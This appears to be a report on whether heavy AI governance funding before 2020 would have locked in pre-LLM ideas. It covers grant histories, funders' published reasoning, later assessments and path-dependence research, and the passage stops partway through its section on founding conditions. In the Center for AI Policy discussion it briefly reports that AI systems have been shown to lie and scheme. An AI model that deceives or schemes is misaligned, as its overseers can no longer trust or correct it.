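# Would heavy funding of AI governance before 2020 have locked in ideas from before large language models?

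## The question and the years it concerns

AI governance is the norms, policies, laws and institutions that shape how people develop and use artificial intelligence (AI), and the work of studying and influencing them. Examples include a safety test that a company runs before releasing a product and a law that forbids the police to scan faces in the street. Before 2020, a few philanthropists who feared that AI might one day cause a catastrophe spent small amounts on research and advice on the subject. In 2023, soon after the chatbot ChatGPT appeared, governments began to want a lot of this advice, and few people were ready to give it.

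AI changed between the 2010s and 2023, which complicates the case that philanthropists should have spent far more on governance, and sooner. Much of the policy work of the 2010s concerned different systems from the ones that alarmed ministers in 2023, and extra money in 2016 would have funded the ideas of that time. People disagree about whether those ideas would have persisted once careers and organisations depended on them.

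### Terms

Narrow AI does one task, such as recognising faces or scoring loan applications. A large language model (LLM) learns from large amounts of text and can do many tasks. The model behind ChatGPT, for example, can draft a contract, explain a chemistry problem or write a program. EU law uses the wider term "general-purpose AI" for models with many uses that the developer need not have foreseen. A regulator can write a rule for loan scoring by thinking about loans, but nobody can list in advance everything that people will do with an LLM.

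The largest funder discussed here is Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It was particularly concerned with transformative AI. *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, a 2020 post by its programme head Luke Muehlhauser, defines this as software with at least as profound an impact on the world's trajectory as the Industrial Revolution. The definition assumes no particular design or set of abilities. In one of the post's examples, narrow systems automate parts of nuclear command in the United States and Russia and cause an unintended war. The funder's stated aim was therefore not tied to one kind of technology, although the people and projects it funded might have been.

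A framing is a shared account of what the problem is, which systems cause it and who should act. For example, people who frame AI as a weapons problem worry about drones that choose their own targets and want diplomats to negotiate a treaty, while people who frame it as a discrimination problem worry about software that screens job applicants and want an equality regulator to act. In this report, a pre-LLM framing is one that formed before 2020, before language models became the centre of AI policy. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, by Campos and Schiff, lists autonomous weapons, job losses and algorithmic bias among the concerns that drove the AI ethics movement up to 2020.

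Lock-in means that a choice persists after the reasons for it have gone, because it has become hard to change. A think tank that hires six weapons-treaty lawyers on five-year contracts will still be looking for weapons-treaty work in the fourth year, even if its director has lost interest in treaties. Capacity means trained people, organisations, contacts and reputation that someone can apply to a policy question. The same six lawyers count as capacity if they can draft a different kind of agreement when the need arises. Much of the dispute is about whether the staff hired with more money would have been tied to their original work or able to move to new questions.

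A policy window is a short period in which governments are unusually ready to act on a problem. Open Philanthropy begins its post with an example from 1991, when the Soviet Union, which had more than 27,000 nuclear weapons, was breaking up. Two foundations, Carnegie and MacArthur, had funded a task force on the danger this posed. In November its experts briefed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, who by Nunn's account built a consensus among senators in three to four weeks. That year the two senators introduced a bill to dismantle and secure the weapons.

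Strategic clarity is knowing which nearer goals would make good long-run outcomes more likely if achieved. For example, a funder with good reason to think that mandatory safety tests would lower the risk of catastrophe would have some strategic clarity. *Components of strategic clarity* distinguishes this from strategic consensus, in which nearly everyone in the field shares the same plan. One group can have a clear plan that other groups reject. The field had little of either. *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, which went to 229 knowledgeable people in October and November 2022 and received 107 replies, still describes limited strategic clarity as a key bottleneck.

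Sign uncertainty is worse than ordinary doubt about whether a project will work. It means not knowing whether success would do good or harm. Strict rules in Europe might make AI safer, for example, or might push its development to countries with lower standards. Open Philanthropy shows the cost with a small calculation. Suppose a grant of $1 million has a 60% chance of achieving nothing and a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit. Its expected value is

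0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 100 = 40 units,

or one unit for every $25,000. Now suppose that 20 of those 60 percentage points belong to an outcome that does 100 units of harm. The expected value becomes

0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × (−100) + 0.4 × 100 = 20 units,

and each unit costs $50,000. The grant is still twice as likely to help as to harm, but it has become half as good a buy.

### From the first grants to the surge

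Open Philanthropy began its AI work in 2015. Campos and Schiff treat that year as a turning point for the whole field, partly because Elon Musk gave $10 million to the new Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. In 2016 Open Philanthropy put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10% or more. Two of its leaders, Berger and Oehlsen, recall in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that this felt very bold at the time.

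In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the neural-network design behind modern language models. They presented it as an advance in machine translation, and a policy specialist who read the paper would have had no obvious reason to change what they worked on. The signs were much clearer in 2020, when OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a language model that could write plausible prose, answer questions and produce simple code after seeing a few examples in its instructions, without separate training for each task. This makes 2020 a reasonable dividing line, because from then on someone who followed the field closely could see where it might be going. Most other people found out in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public.

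Government attention surged in the following year. An open letter called for a pause in AI development, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google and spoke about the dangers, and the heads of the leading AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. According to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, the British government announced £100 million on 24 April 2023 for a taskforce on the new models. That autumn President Biden signed an executive order on AI, and Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Campos and Schiff describe a surge of opportunities and demands for the field's few experts. Someone who started work on AI governance in 2016 would have had seven years to prepare by then.

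### What philanthropists spent

No complete record of funding exists for these years, but grant records and one estimate from the time show roughly how much was spent. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) put total spending by groups working explicitly on the dangers of superintelligent machines at $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016, and forecast $10.5 million for 2017. Most of that went to technical research. The category closest to governance, "AI strategy", accounted for about $0.9 million, $1.5 million and a forecast $2.1 million in those years, most of it at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Some of this work was too abstract to count as policy, so these figures are probably too high for governance, though they leave out people who worked only on near-term AI policy.

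Open Philanthropy lists 37 grants between 2015 and 2020 that had governance as at least part of their purpose. It guessed that 22 of them went almost wholly to governance, and it made 14 of those 22 in 2020. Most of the earlier ones were modest. Open Philanthropy's *UCLA School of Law — AI Governance* records $1,536,222 in May 2017 to hire two fellows for three years and pay for research and meetings. Good Ventures' *Yale University — Research on the Global Politics of AI* records $299,320 two months later for the political scientist Allan Dafoe, and Open Philanthropy added about $430,000 in 2018 when Dafoe's work moved to Oxford. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* records a January 2019 award of $55 million over five years to a Washington think tank known as CSET, about 24 times the other three grants combined.

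| Year | Open Philanthropy grants with some governance purpose | Of these, over 90% for governance | Rough governance spending by funders worried about catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2015 | 1 | 0 | $1 million |
| 2016 | 4 | 1 | $1.5 million |
| 2017 | 6 | 3 | $2–3 million |
| 2018 | 7 | 3 | $2–4 million |
| 2019 | 2 | 1 | $11 million or more |
| 2020 | 17 | 14 | $11 million or more |

The last column counts money in the year it was probably used, so a fifth of the CSET grant falls in each of 2019 and 2020. The column is only a rough guide, and including one other grant could change it a lot. In 2017 Open Philanthropy granted $30 million to OpenAI, then a non-profit, and guessed that between 35% and 90% of this supported governance work. Counting that share would add between $10.5 million and $27 million, more than all the other governance money before 2019. The table leaves the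 grant out because OpenAI's main work was building AI.

Donors with other concerns were spending too. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Donors Pour $583 Million Into Artificial Intelligence Programs and Research* reports that the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman gave $10 million to start a fund for the ethics and governance of AI, a joint project of the MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. His gift exceeds the first four rows of the table combined. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* records a further $2 million to CSET in November 2019 for two years' work on AI and cybersecurity.

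### Three ways of spending more

Heavy funding here means five to ten times what funders worried about catastrophe actually spent before 2020. On the rough figures above, they spent about $20 million from 2015 to 2019, so heavy funding would have been $100 million to $200 million. For comparison, *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates that Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million on AI safety of every kind in 2023. At the low end, the extra money would have kept an organisation the size of CSET running from 2015, four years before CSET opened. Its effect on people's ideas would have depended heavily on how the funders spent it.

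Funders could have made larger flexible grants to the same groups. This is closest to what happened. Berger and Oehlsen write that the funder gave its early grantees substantial freedom to follow their own approaches, and that many of them disagreed about both the risks and the remedies. More money would have paid for more researchers and given them more time. A researcher can change subject between papers, mostly losing some unfinished work and some pride. Lock-in could still develop more slowly, through reputations and the choice of whom to train.

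Mass hiring into new policy centres would have depended on the supply of recruits. AI Impacts observed in 2017 that the pipeline for non-technical work was harder to specify and improve than the one for technical research, and suggested building a master's or doctoral course for the purpose. A centre that hired quickly would probably have recruited from neighbouring fields such as arms control or privacy law, and the staff's expertise would have shaped its agenda. To change direction later, the director would have had to retrain or replace people, and perhaps explain the change to officials who had come to rely on the old expertise. But the centre would already have had staff, an office and government contacts when an opportunity to influence policy arose.

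The money could also have paid for campaigns for specific laws, including lobbyists, coalitions and draft bills. The risk here is premature advocacy, which means campaigning for a policy before its advocates can tell whether it would help or harm. This sign uncertainty matters most for laws, because a law stays in force after its sponsors change their minds. A 2018 statute might have defined AI in a way that covered loan-scoring software but not chatbots, and amending it would have required a new majority. A failed campaign would have left no statute, but its supporters would still have been on record as wanting one.

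Any real expansion would have mixed all of these, but evidence about one does not transfer easily to another. For example, finding that think tanks readily change the subjects they study would be little evidence about whether statutes are easy to amend.

### The two opposed views

One view holds that heavy early funding would have entrenched work on the wrong problems. Funders can only pay for projects that applicants can describe, and in 2016 applicants could describe autonomous weapons, biased algorithms and lost jobs much better than they could describe an LLM. With several times the money, several times as many people would have built their reputations on those subjects. When language models arrived, these people would have had a strong incentive to present them as a new instance of the old problem, and they would already have held the posts and earned the trust from officials that newcomers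 needed. Laws written for narrow AI would have made matters worse, and a few failed campaigns might have used up legislators' goodwill. If this view is right, the small budgets of the 2010s did little harm and may have been lucky, since they left money unspent and the field open for people who could see the technology they were dealing with.

The other view is that early money mostly builds capacity that stays useful as AI changes. It takes years to learn how a ministry drafts a rule, or to become someone whose calls a senator's staff will return, and very little of this depends on the kind of AI involved. GPT-3 came out more than two years before ChatGPT, so an organisation that already had staff and savings could have used that time to learn about large language models. A policy window can close before a new institute is ready. Holders of this view accept that some early work would have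 been wasted, but they think this loss would have been small compared with that of having too few experienced people to send when governments finally asked for help.

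## What funders and researchers argued, then and since

Several people who gave out AI governance funding, or hoped to receive it, published their reasons for spending it slowly, mostly on forums whose readers already shared their worries. Nearly all of them had a job or a budget at stake. They knew the obstacles to spending more from their own work, but they could only guess what would have happened if more had been spent.

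### The case for waiting in 2017

Carrick Flynn made a detailed case for holding back in *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* (2017). Flynn recruited staff for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and managed its AI strategy programme. The post was written for effective altruists, people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, many of whom wanted to work on AI policy. Flynn warned that most of them, however talented, could not contribute directly yet because nobody knew which policies to ask for.

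The post gives examples of questions nobody could answer, such as whether governments should tighten or loosen intellectual property law for machine learning, whether they should set up a national AI laboratory or make developers strictly liable for accidents, and how they should regulate lethal autonomous weapons. Flynn had heard thoughtful people argue, tentatively, that opposing such weapons might do harm and that weaker cybersecurity might do good. Only three recommendations to governments seemed safe, which were to fund safety research, commit to using AI for the common good, and avoid arms races. A fourth, for joint research projects between governments on neutral ground, was more doubtful. Miles Brundage, commenting on the draft, pointed out that a big new project might leak information and politicise the subject, and that governments could instead subsidise developers who opened themselves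 to inspection.

Flynn thought it wise to wait because of path dependence, the tendency of early choices to make later ones harder to reverse. A group that has just lobbied a law through a legislature will struggle to pass its opposite, and it is much easier to start an arms race than to stop one. Flynn therefore thought the field should first do disentanglement research, the post's term for work on questions so vague that no established method applies to them. Ben Garfinkel, another commenter on the draft, gave the example of setting out the plausible ways in which AI might develop and working out how the policy implications differ. Researchers could then say, for instance, that a policy would help in two scenarios and fail in a third. Garfinkel also asked whether issues such as autonomous weapons could be separated from the problems that much more capable systems would bring. With an answer,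 a funder could have judged whether weapons specialists were likely to be useful later, but nobody had one in 2017.

Flynn still wanted readers to acquire skills, take influential jobs (especially in the US federal government) and stay in touch, because there might be only a narrow window in which a great many of them would have to act at short notice. The post was therefore not an argument for a small field. On early funding, it supports paying for capacity and opposes paying for campaigns. Large new policy centres don't fit clearly into either category. One reviewer of the draft remarked that the field desperately needed new institutions, but that nobody could know which to build until more of the basic questions had been answered.

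The post is now labelled "no longer endorsed", but the label does not show which parts Flynn came to reject. The post is therefore good evidence only of what a well-placed insider believed in 2017. Even then, some reviewers doubted that disentanglement was so central and thought more concrete questions were ready for study. Flynn was also recruiting for an institute that specialised in disentanglement research.

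In the comments, a user named klevanoff replied that inaction has lasting effects too. If AI strategists declined to recommend policies, other people would do so, mostly with less care, and would earn the reputation and contacts that bring influence later. China had published a national AI strategy a few months before, and the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, already had an AI programme. Klevanoff, who claimed an inside view of this world, was confident that AI would not stay neglected for long, and added that early mistakes do less damage, at least when someone can undo them. Klevanoff asked how much uncertainty the field should accept, but did not call for immediate action.

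Klevanoff also expected early movers to frame the debate, since people tend to hold on to the first account of a subject that they hear. On this view, it would be better for officials to first hear about AI as a safety problem than as a source of military advantage. But the same persistence worries people about lock-in, because a bad first framing could do as much lasting harm as a good one does good. Much then depends on how general the framing is. "These systems may behave in ways that their makers did not intend" applies to both loan-scoring programs and chatbots, while "Ban drones that choose their own targets" applies only to drones.

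Another comment under Flynn's post, written five years before ChatGPT, addressed narrow AI more directly than either of these. The commenter observed that politicians were preparing for narrow AI, particularly for forecasts that it would destroy 30% or more of jobs within 20 years, but were ignoring general AI because it seemed more than 20 years away. The commenter suggested that people who cared about general AI should work on narrow AI policy anyway, build reputations there, and make it clear that this was only the first battle in a war. They could stay in contact with the researchers and change their recommendations when the picture became clearer. The plan therefore allowed for adapting, but nobody in the thread asked whether people who had spent five years on job losses would still see that work as only a first step.

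### Too few people to fund

Flynn was short of suitable recruits, and funders had the same trouble from the other side. Open Philanthropy's 2020 post gives sign uncertainty as a reason for caution, and its example of the $1 million grant is worth taking further. Keep the 40% chance of gaining 100 units, and write *h* for the chance of losing 100. The expected value is

0.4 × 100 − *h* × 100 = 40 − 100*h* units.

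If *h* is 0.3, the grant is worth 10 units, and each unit costs $100,000, four times the price with no risk of harm. If *h* is 0.4, the grant is worth nothing. A bigger budget does not improve the return per dollar, because ten grants with the same odds cost ten times as much and produce at most ten times the expected benefit.

Research can help, though. In the original example, which had a 20% chance of harm, if a study could reveal the harmful case in advance, the funder would make the grant only 80% of the time. The average cost would fall to $800,000, and the funder would still expect 40 units. Leaving aside the cost of the study, each unit would cost $20,000 instead of $50,000. This helps explain why Open Philanthropy favoured research into which goals were worth pursuing, and why it had no settled list of such goals in 2020.

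The saving disappears if the research gives no answer, and by July 2021 its record was poor. That month Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the governance programme, published a more personal account for readers who shared the programme's concerns. Muehlhauser had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with experienced people in the field, but they still disagreed about whether faster or slower AI progress would be safer, and there was perhaps less agreement than a few years before. Several people, including Muehlhauser, had tried to do the clarifying research without clearly improving matters, and the bottleneck Flynn described had by then lasted four years.

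Muehlhauser described three bottlenecks, each of which made the others worse. Very few people were longtermists, meaning people who give great weight to the effects of present choices on the distant future, and fewer still had skills that suited AI governance. The field lacked strategic clarity. And it was hard to define research projects that could supply it unless the researchers themselves thought about the problem in longtermist terms. Open Philanthropy could have paid anyone competent to pursue its goals, whatever they believed, if it had known what those goals were, and it could have asked like-minded researchers to find them if it had had plenty of such researchers. It had neither, and could not easily contract the work out.

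The shortage of people to hire was severe. Muehlhauser started from an estimate of about 6,500 active effective altruists, 40% of whom had put the long-term future first in a survey. That makes 2,600 people worldwide across all professions, which Muehlhauser rounded to "a few thousand". Heavy funding would have added $80 million to $180 million to what funders spent from 2015 to 2019, or $16 million to $36 million a year. If each post cost $200,000 a year with overheads, that would have paid for 80 to 180 more people. In 2017, the Future of Humanity Institute was recruiting as hard as it could and struggling to find a handful.

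Most of the extra money would therefore have gone to people with other agendas, as had already happened on a small scale. Muehlhauser wrote that the vast majority of the programme's governance grants had supported people who, to Muehlhauser's knowledge, were not sympathetic to longtermism and might never have heard of it. Those grants had passed a demanding test. Since about 2015 the programme had struggled to find enough good grants to spend money as quickly as it wished, so to spend five times as much, it would have had to lower its standards or wait for the field to grow.

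Work done for other reasons can still be useful to AI governance. The 2020 post lists work that Muehlhauser thought had helped, whatever its motive, including studies of the computer chip supply chain, methods for checking that machine-learning systems are reliable, and seminars for congressional staff. An analyst who studies chip factories may care only about trade or defence, but almost any powerful AI requires chips, so that expertise would remain useful through a change in technology much more than expertise in one kind of weapon or hiring software. Open Philanthropy chose its grantees partly for their relevance to transformative AI, and a funder in a hurry might have chosen less well.

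A commenter with experience of long-term planning in government doubted that clarity was so hard to reach. The commenter told Muehlhauser that such work was neglected and fairly easy, and suggested a goal they thought nobody should object to, which was to equip the people who would have to make decisions about AI in a crisis to make them well. Muehlhauser answered that people had done a fair amount of this work in private, and that it had usually failed to persuade anyone who did not already agree. There was no consensus even on making governments generally better informed, though critics objected more often that it would matter little than that it would do harm. If the strongest objection to training officials was that it might not be decisive, then uncertainty about whether a measure would help or harm, which counted so heavily against new laws, counted much less against this kind of early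 capacity-building.

Muehlhauser had a stake in this account, since a grantmaker with unspent money would rather blame a lack of good projects than a lack of effort in finding them. Both explanations may be partly right. In a review Open Philanthropy published in 2024, its chief executive, Alexander Berger, admitted that it had hired too slowly for its work on catastrophic risks. Between 2019 and 2022, its grants in that area grew more than sevenfold while the number of programme staff only doubled. A larger team might have found more to fund in the earlier years as well.

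### The lock-in argument in four premises

The argument that heavy early funding would have done more harm than good is now fairly easy to reconstruct. It has four premises:

1. The extra money would have bought the framings that were current at the time.
2. The people and organisations that it paid for would have kept those framings after the technology changed.
3. The field would therefore have been worse placed in 2023 than the small field that actually existed.
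4. Funders who held the money back could have spent it well later.

Nobody put the argument in terms of language models before 2020. Flynn worried about laws and arms races, and Muehlhauser about goals that might turn out to be harmful. Both were unsure how AI would develop, and neither predicted that a program trained to continue text would make expertise in weapons treaties seem outdated. The language-model version of the argument depends on hindsight. Someone in 2016 could have said that any framing would probably age badly, but not which parts would age worst or when it would be safe to start spending.

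Muehlhauser's evidence supports the claim about what the money would have bought, but it shows only that the recipients would have had other concerns. Some of those concerns, such as chip supply, are still relevant.

Writing from the time gives much less support to the claim that people would have kept their framings. Flynn's examples of path dependence are a law and an arms race, which bind everyone, so they show little about how researchers choose their subjects. In 2021 Muehlhauser listed the research since 2015 that had been most informative about AI governance, including GPT-3 and OpenAI's studies of how language models improve as they grow. This is slight evidence against the claim, because it shows that the programme's head had noticed the change within about a year. But his job was to look for such changes, and an expert on drone treaties had less reason to.

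An organisation can stay stuck on old ideas without making the field worse off. Suppose a donor had paid for 30 experts on autonomous weapons in 2016, and all 30 were still writing about them in 2023. The donor would have wasted a good deal of money, but the field would have been no worse off unless those experts had hindered others, for example by persuading ministers that a weapons treaty would deal with the problem. Supporters of the lock-in argument have to show how this kind of harm would have happened.

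The whole argument is also less likely to be true than any one of its premises. Someone who thinks each premise is 70% likely, given the ones before it, should put the chance that all four hold at 0.7⁴, or about 24%. Heavy funding could still have been a mistake for another reason, such as poor value for money, but evidence that it would have achieved little does not establish that it would have done damage.

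### Judgements made with hindsight

After ChatGPT's release, people who had taken part in the early work began to assess its value. In *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, Berger (2024) writes from the funder's side that Open Philanthropy was surprised by how much public interest AI attracted, but that the technology had not caught it off guard. Many of its grantees had worked on the risks for years and were "well-prepared to play important roles" when the policy debate arrived. Berger thinks that without the early work, fewer people with relevant experience would have been able to help, and policymakers would have acted more slowly.

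If that is right, at least some early grantees adapted, which counts against the idea that staff keep their framings whatever happens. It is weaker evidence about heavy funding, because these grantees were a small group that a cautious funder had picked with transformative AI in mind. The dispute is about the much larger and less carefully chosen group that could have been hired with more money. Berger's most prominent example is the one-sentence statement on extinction risk from the Center for AI Safety, which opened only in 2022 and so had no pre-2020 framing to change. Berger also leads the organisation whose performance the document reports, and the document was meant partly for possible donors and recruits.

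The same review also shows that money saved for later can lose its value. During 2022 the assets available to Open Philanthropy fell by about half, largely because of the price of Meta shares, and had recovered only about half of the loss when Berger wrote. The FTX Future Fund, another large donor to work on catastrophic risk, collapsed late that year with the cryptocurrency exchange behind it, in the same month that OpenAI released ChatGPT. Open Philanthropy had expected the fund eventually to give tens of billions of dollars. A philanthropist who had saved through the 2010s to spend at that point would have found that much of the field's expected money had gone. Berger also describes how the organisation's work on preventing lead poisoning was held up because it repeatedly chose to gather more information before acting. Each decision seemed reasonable at the time, but together they led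 to what Berger calls a "painfully long delay".

In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, a written dialogue from after the surge of 2023, habryka and OliviaJ debated whether anyone would have listened earlier. Habryka said that for about five years, people who worked on governance had been the loudest voices against talking publicly about extinction, because they feared it would make the field look foolish and spoil its chances with officials. Habryka thought policy began to move only when others ignored this advice and published open letters, which the field could have done at least a year sooner, and perhaps as early as 2015, when Bill Gates and Elon Musk were already paying attention. OliviaJ was not convinced that anyone could have spoken so loudly before ChatGPT without the backlash that people feared.

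Neither was neutral. OliviaJ had moved to Washington and become more sympathetic to the discretion of people who work with government, while habryka objected to those people's habit of hiding their connections with one another. Habryka also suggested an alternative explanation, that everything depended on ChatGPT and GPT-4, but did not claim to know which was true. Their disagreement matters a good deal for the funding question. If officials would have listened in 2015, a well-funded field could have changed policy years earlier, and its framing would have mattered from the start. If they would not, early money could only have prepared people for later, and the case for it depends on how useful those people would still have been by then.

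Readers continued the argument in the comments on the dialogue. One, who disclosed a job at OpenAI, proposed that people take the risks of AI seriously in proportion to how seriously they take the prospect of human-level AI, so the wave of interest in regulation was probably not feasible before ChatGPT. The same commenter thought the most worried people had been far too pessimistic about governance, and had predicted as much at the time. Another reader said they had been pessimistic about policy from about 2018 to 2021. They had known of no policy that would help, and had distrusted colleagues who wanted positions of power without knowing what they would do with them. People who openly planned to gain power first and choose policies later had worried this reader less. The events of 2023 changed the reader's mind about whether anything could alarm the public, but they still thought it dangerous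 to seek influence before having ideas for using it.

That reader's worry is an objection to the view that capacity is always worth having, because people with money, contacts and no clear purpose will find something to do, and it may be harmful. The reader notes that people worried about AI helped found OpenAI and Anthropic, but is unsure whether the results have been good or bad. *the failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers* argues more strongly that the early worriers inspired the laboratories they now fear, by spreading the belief that superintelligent AI was achievable and supremely powerful. If so, early advocacy did the most damage because advocates expected very capable general systems and convinced people who then set out to build them. That damage had nothing to do with narrow AI, and more money before 2020 could have made it worse even if every organisation it paid for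 had adapted perfectly to language models.

A grantmaker at Open Philanthropy has since defended the quieter work, arguing that most concrete progress against the worst risks, including export controls on chips and AI companies' safety policies, came from dozens of people who worked for years, mostly out of public view. That fits Flynn's advice to take influential jobs and be ready. The grantmaker is also crediting the kind of people their own team funds.

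Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, is more self-critical. Open Philanthropy committed roughly $50 million to technical safety research in 2024, which Berger judged too slow. Senior staff had been hard to hire, and the funder was disappointed with the results of its earlier technical grants. Meanwhile, AI had improved so much that researchers could run experiments on risks they had previously only predicted. Open Philanthropy's low opinion of such research had been accurate before this change, but the funder did not revise it fast enough.

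This is a kind of lock-in within the funder itself. The lock-in argument works only if funders who wait notice when it is time to spend, and this one noticed late despite its full-time interest in AI. But the delay began with disappointing early grants, so heavier spending in the 2010s might have produced more disappointment and an even longer delay. Berger was writing about technical research, and governance may differ. Since Berger was explaining the organisation's own mistake, there is less reason to suspect flattery here than in the 2024 review.

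On policy, Berger found that governments were less interested in AI safety in 2024 than in 2023. California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required developers to assess risks before releasing their systems, forums in the US Senate led to no significant legislation, and a well-organised lobby against safety rules appeared. Berger had not foreseen opposition on this scale and wondered whether advocates had overstepped, since the first version of the California bill seems to have mobilised some influential opponents. That bill was about the most advanced models, so its troubles did not come from an outdated framing. They suggest that advocates can provoke a backlash even when they understand the technology, and that money released in 2023 could be used for perhaps a year before political conditions became less favourable.

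In 2025 the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, published a series of posts arguing against further delay. It estimated that US AI governance had three researchers for every advocate, and fewer than 60 full-time advocates in all, while Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon alone employed 299 federal lobbyists in 2024. The Center argued that delay could not prevent opposition, because companies that large would notice a safety bill whenever it appeared. It also argued that waiting would not make advocates more skilful, because they learn by trying to persuade politicians, organise volunteers and get quoted in the press, not by writing papers alone.

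If that is how people develop the skill, the cautious budgets of the 2010s had a drawback that Flynn's advice did not account for. A campaign on a modest AI bill in 2018 would have trained people, even if the bill had been about loan-scoring software and had failed. The series also recommends that beginners practise on less controversial policies or in state politics, where mistakes do less damage.

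The Center for AI Policy's case against waiting for better knowledge is harder to apply to the past. The Center grants that radical uncertainty makes sense at the very beginning of a field, and that it used to be sensible to let a new technology settle for a few years before regulating it. By 2025, it argues, researchers had shown experimentally that AI systems sometimes lie and scheme, and the technology was changing too quickly to be expected to settle. Neither of these reasons to act was available in 2016. The Center's own model bill shows how advocates can allow for change once they know roughly what they are regulating. The bill would identify the most advanced systems partly by the amount of computation used to train them, a measure that may become obsolete, and would set up an office to revise the thresholds. The Center had a clear interest in its conclusion, since in the same post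 it urges donors to fund existing advocacy groups generously and names itself first.

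## Research on why organisations get stuck and how they adapt

The people who gave and received early grants could only guess whether staff hired in 2016 would have switched to working on language models. Economists, sociologists and political scientists have studied similar questions about railways, charities and government agencies since the 1950s. They weren't writing about AI institutes, so some of their explanations may not hold in an office of perhaps 20 people who write reports and brief officials.

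### Increasing returns

Some choices become more attractive as more people make them. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagines an island where cars arrive all at once and nobody minds which side of the road to use. One side gets ahead by chance, later drivers join it, and soon everybody drives there. The side they settle on need not be the better one, and paying a few drivers to switch would achieve nothing.

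Arthur then built a model in which buyers choose between two technologies, A and B. Half the buyers naturally prefer A and half prefer B. They arrive in random order, and each buys once and never switches. Every purchase makes that technology more valuable to later buyers. For someone who prefers A, let *a* and *b* be the values of the two technologies before anyone has bought either, *m* and *n* the numbers of earlier purchases of A and B, and *r* the value that each purchase adds. This person will buy B anyway if

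*b* + *rn* > *a* + *rm*, or in other words if *n* − *m* > (*a* − *b*)/*r*.

At first each buyer chooses the technology they naturally prefer, and the lead shifts back and forth at random. Eventually one technology gets far enough ahead to win over buyers who would have preferred the other, and from then on everyone buys it.

The same arithmetic applies to recruits choosing between autonomous weapons and general-purpose AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each recruit values their preferred subject 10 units more than the other, and that every colleague already working on a subject makes it worth 2 units more. Once weapons has over five more people than general-purpose AI, even recruits who prefer general-purpose AI choose weapons. Suppose language models then make general-purpose AI worth 40 units more to everyone. Before counting colleagues, recruits who already preferred it now value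 it 50 units more than weapons, and the others value it 30 units more. If weapons leads by 10 people, that lead is worth only 20 units, so every new recruit chooses general-purpose AI, but a lead of 30 people is worth 60 units, so every new recruit still chooses weapons.

So a large field can stay stuck after a shock that frees a small one, as critics of heavy funding fear. But this depends on *r*, the number of units each colleague adds. If each adds only half a unit, a lead of 30 people is worth 15 units, so every recruit moves to the new subject. The fear is therefore justified only if people's work benefits greatly from having colleagues in the same subject.

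Arthur thought most real cases were simpler than the model. People adopt something because it suits the conditions of the time, and by the time those conditions change, they have built equipment and habits around it. In 1873 Christopher Sholes arranged the QWERTY keyboard to stop a typewriter's bars from jamming. Typists learned the layout and teachers taught it, and it remained in use after typewriter bars had disappeared. Arthur also described markets in which no single technology took over. Two kinds of cotton-spinning machine shared the industry until the 1920s because manufacturers had access to different qualities of cotton. AI governance might also have stayed mixed if defence ministries had wanted weapons lawyers while trade ministries wanted experts on chips.

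Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, applied these ideas to government. Pierson took over Arthur's four conditions for increasing returns:

- It costs a lot to set something up.
- People get better at it with practice.
- It works better when others do the same.
- People expect others to choose it, and so choose it themselves.

A small policy institute meets the first condition only weakly, since its offices and payroll suit any subject. Learning through practice matters more, but only some of what staff learn is specific to their subject, such as who matters at the weapons talks in Geneva. Other skills are general, such as how to brief a minister in ten minutes. Researchers can also change their minds after finishing a paper, which the buyers in Arthur's model can never do.

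The last two conditions depend on what happens outside the institute, and Pierson argues that path dependence is often strongest there, among organisations that have grown to fit one another. An institute could stop working on autonomous weapons within a month, but if a UN forum, two university courses, a foundation's grant programme and a defence ministry desk all dealt with weapons, it would lose its audience and its supply of recruits. A heavily funded field would have been much more likely to build such a network than the small one that existed. Expectations would have strengthened the network. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, notes that even rational expectations about what others will choose can make lock-in worse. Students who expect jobs in weapons policy will train for them, and employers will then find plenty of them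 to hire.

Pierson thinks politics is more prone to getting stuck than business is. A firm with a bad product loses customers, but a ministry with a bad policy may not notice for years. A politician who changes course faces the drawbacks now, while a successor enjoys the benefits. People also fit new information into the "mental maps" they already have, and tend to filter out whatever contradicts them. An arms-control specialist in 2023 might have found it easiest to understand a chatbot as another weapon to count and inspect.

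Economists have disputed parts of this. Pierson reports that critics deny that superior technologies lost in several of the famous cases. Two of them, Liebowitz and Margolis, also argue that a bad outcome counts as inefficient only if someone could have known better at the time. That is a fair standard for judging a funder's decision in 2016, since nobody then could have known which subjects would go out of date, but it does not help establish how well placed the field would have been in 2023. Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, complains that the term has spread to almost any process where someone can claim to find increasing returns. Pierson himself claims only that change on an established path continues within bounds until something disrupts whatever was holding the path in place. The arrival of ChatGPT could have been such a disruption.

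### Founding conditions and inertia

Arthur Stinchcombe proposed a different mechanism in *Social Structure and Organizations* (1965). He noticed that industries keep traces of the period in which they arose. Industries older than the factory, for example, still relied unusually heavily on self-employed people and unpaid family workers in the twentieth century. Stinchcombe gave three possible reasons. The old form may still work best, tradition and vested interests may protect it, or the organisation may face no competitor that would force it to change. The third reason fits a policy institute with a secure grant fairly well.

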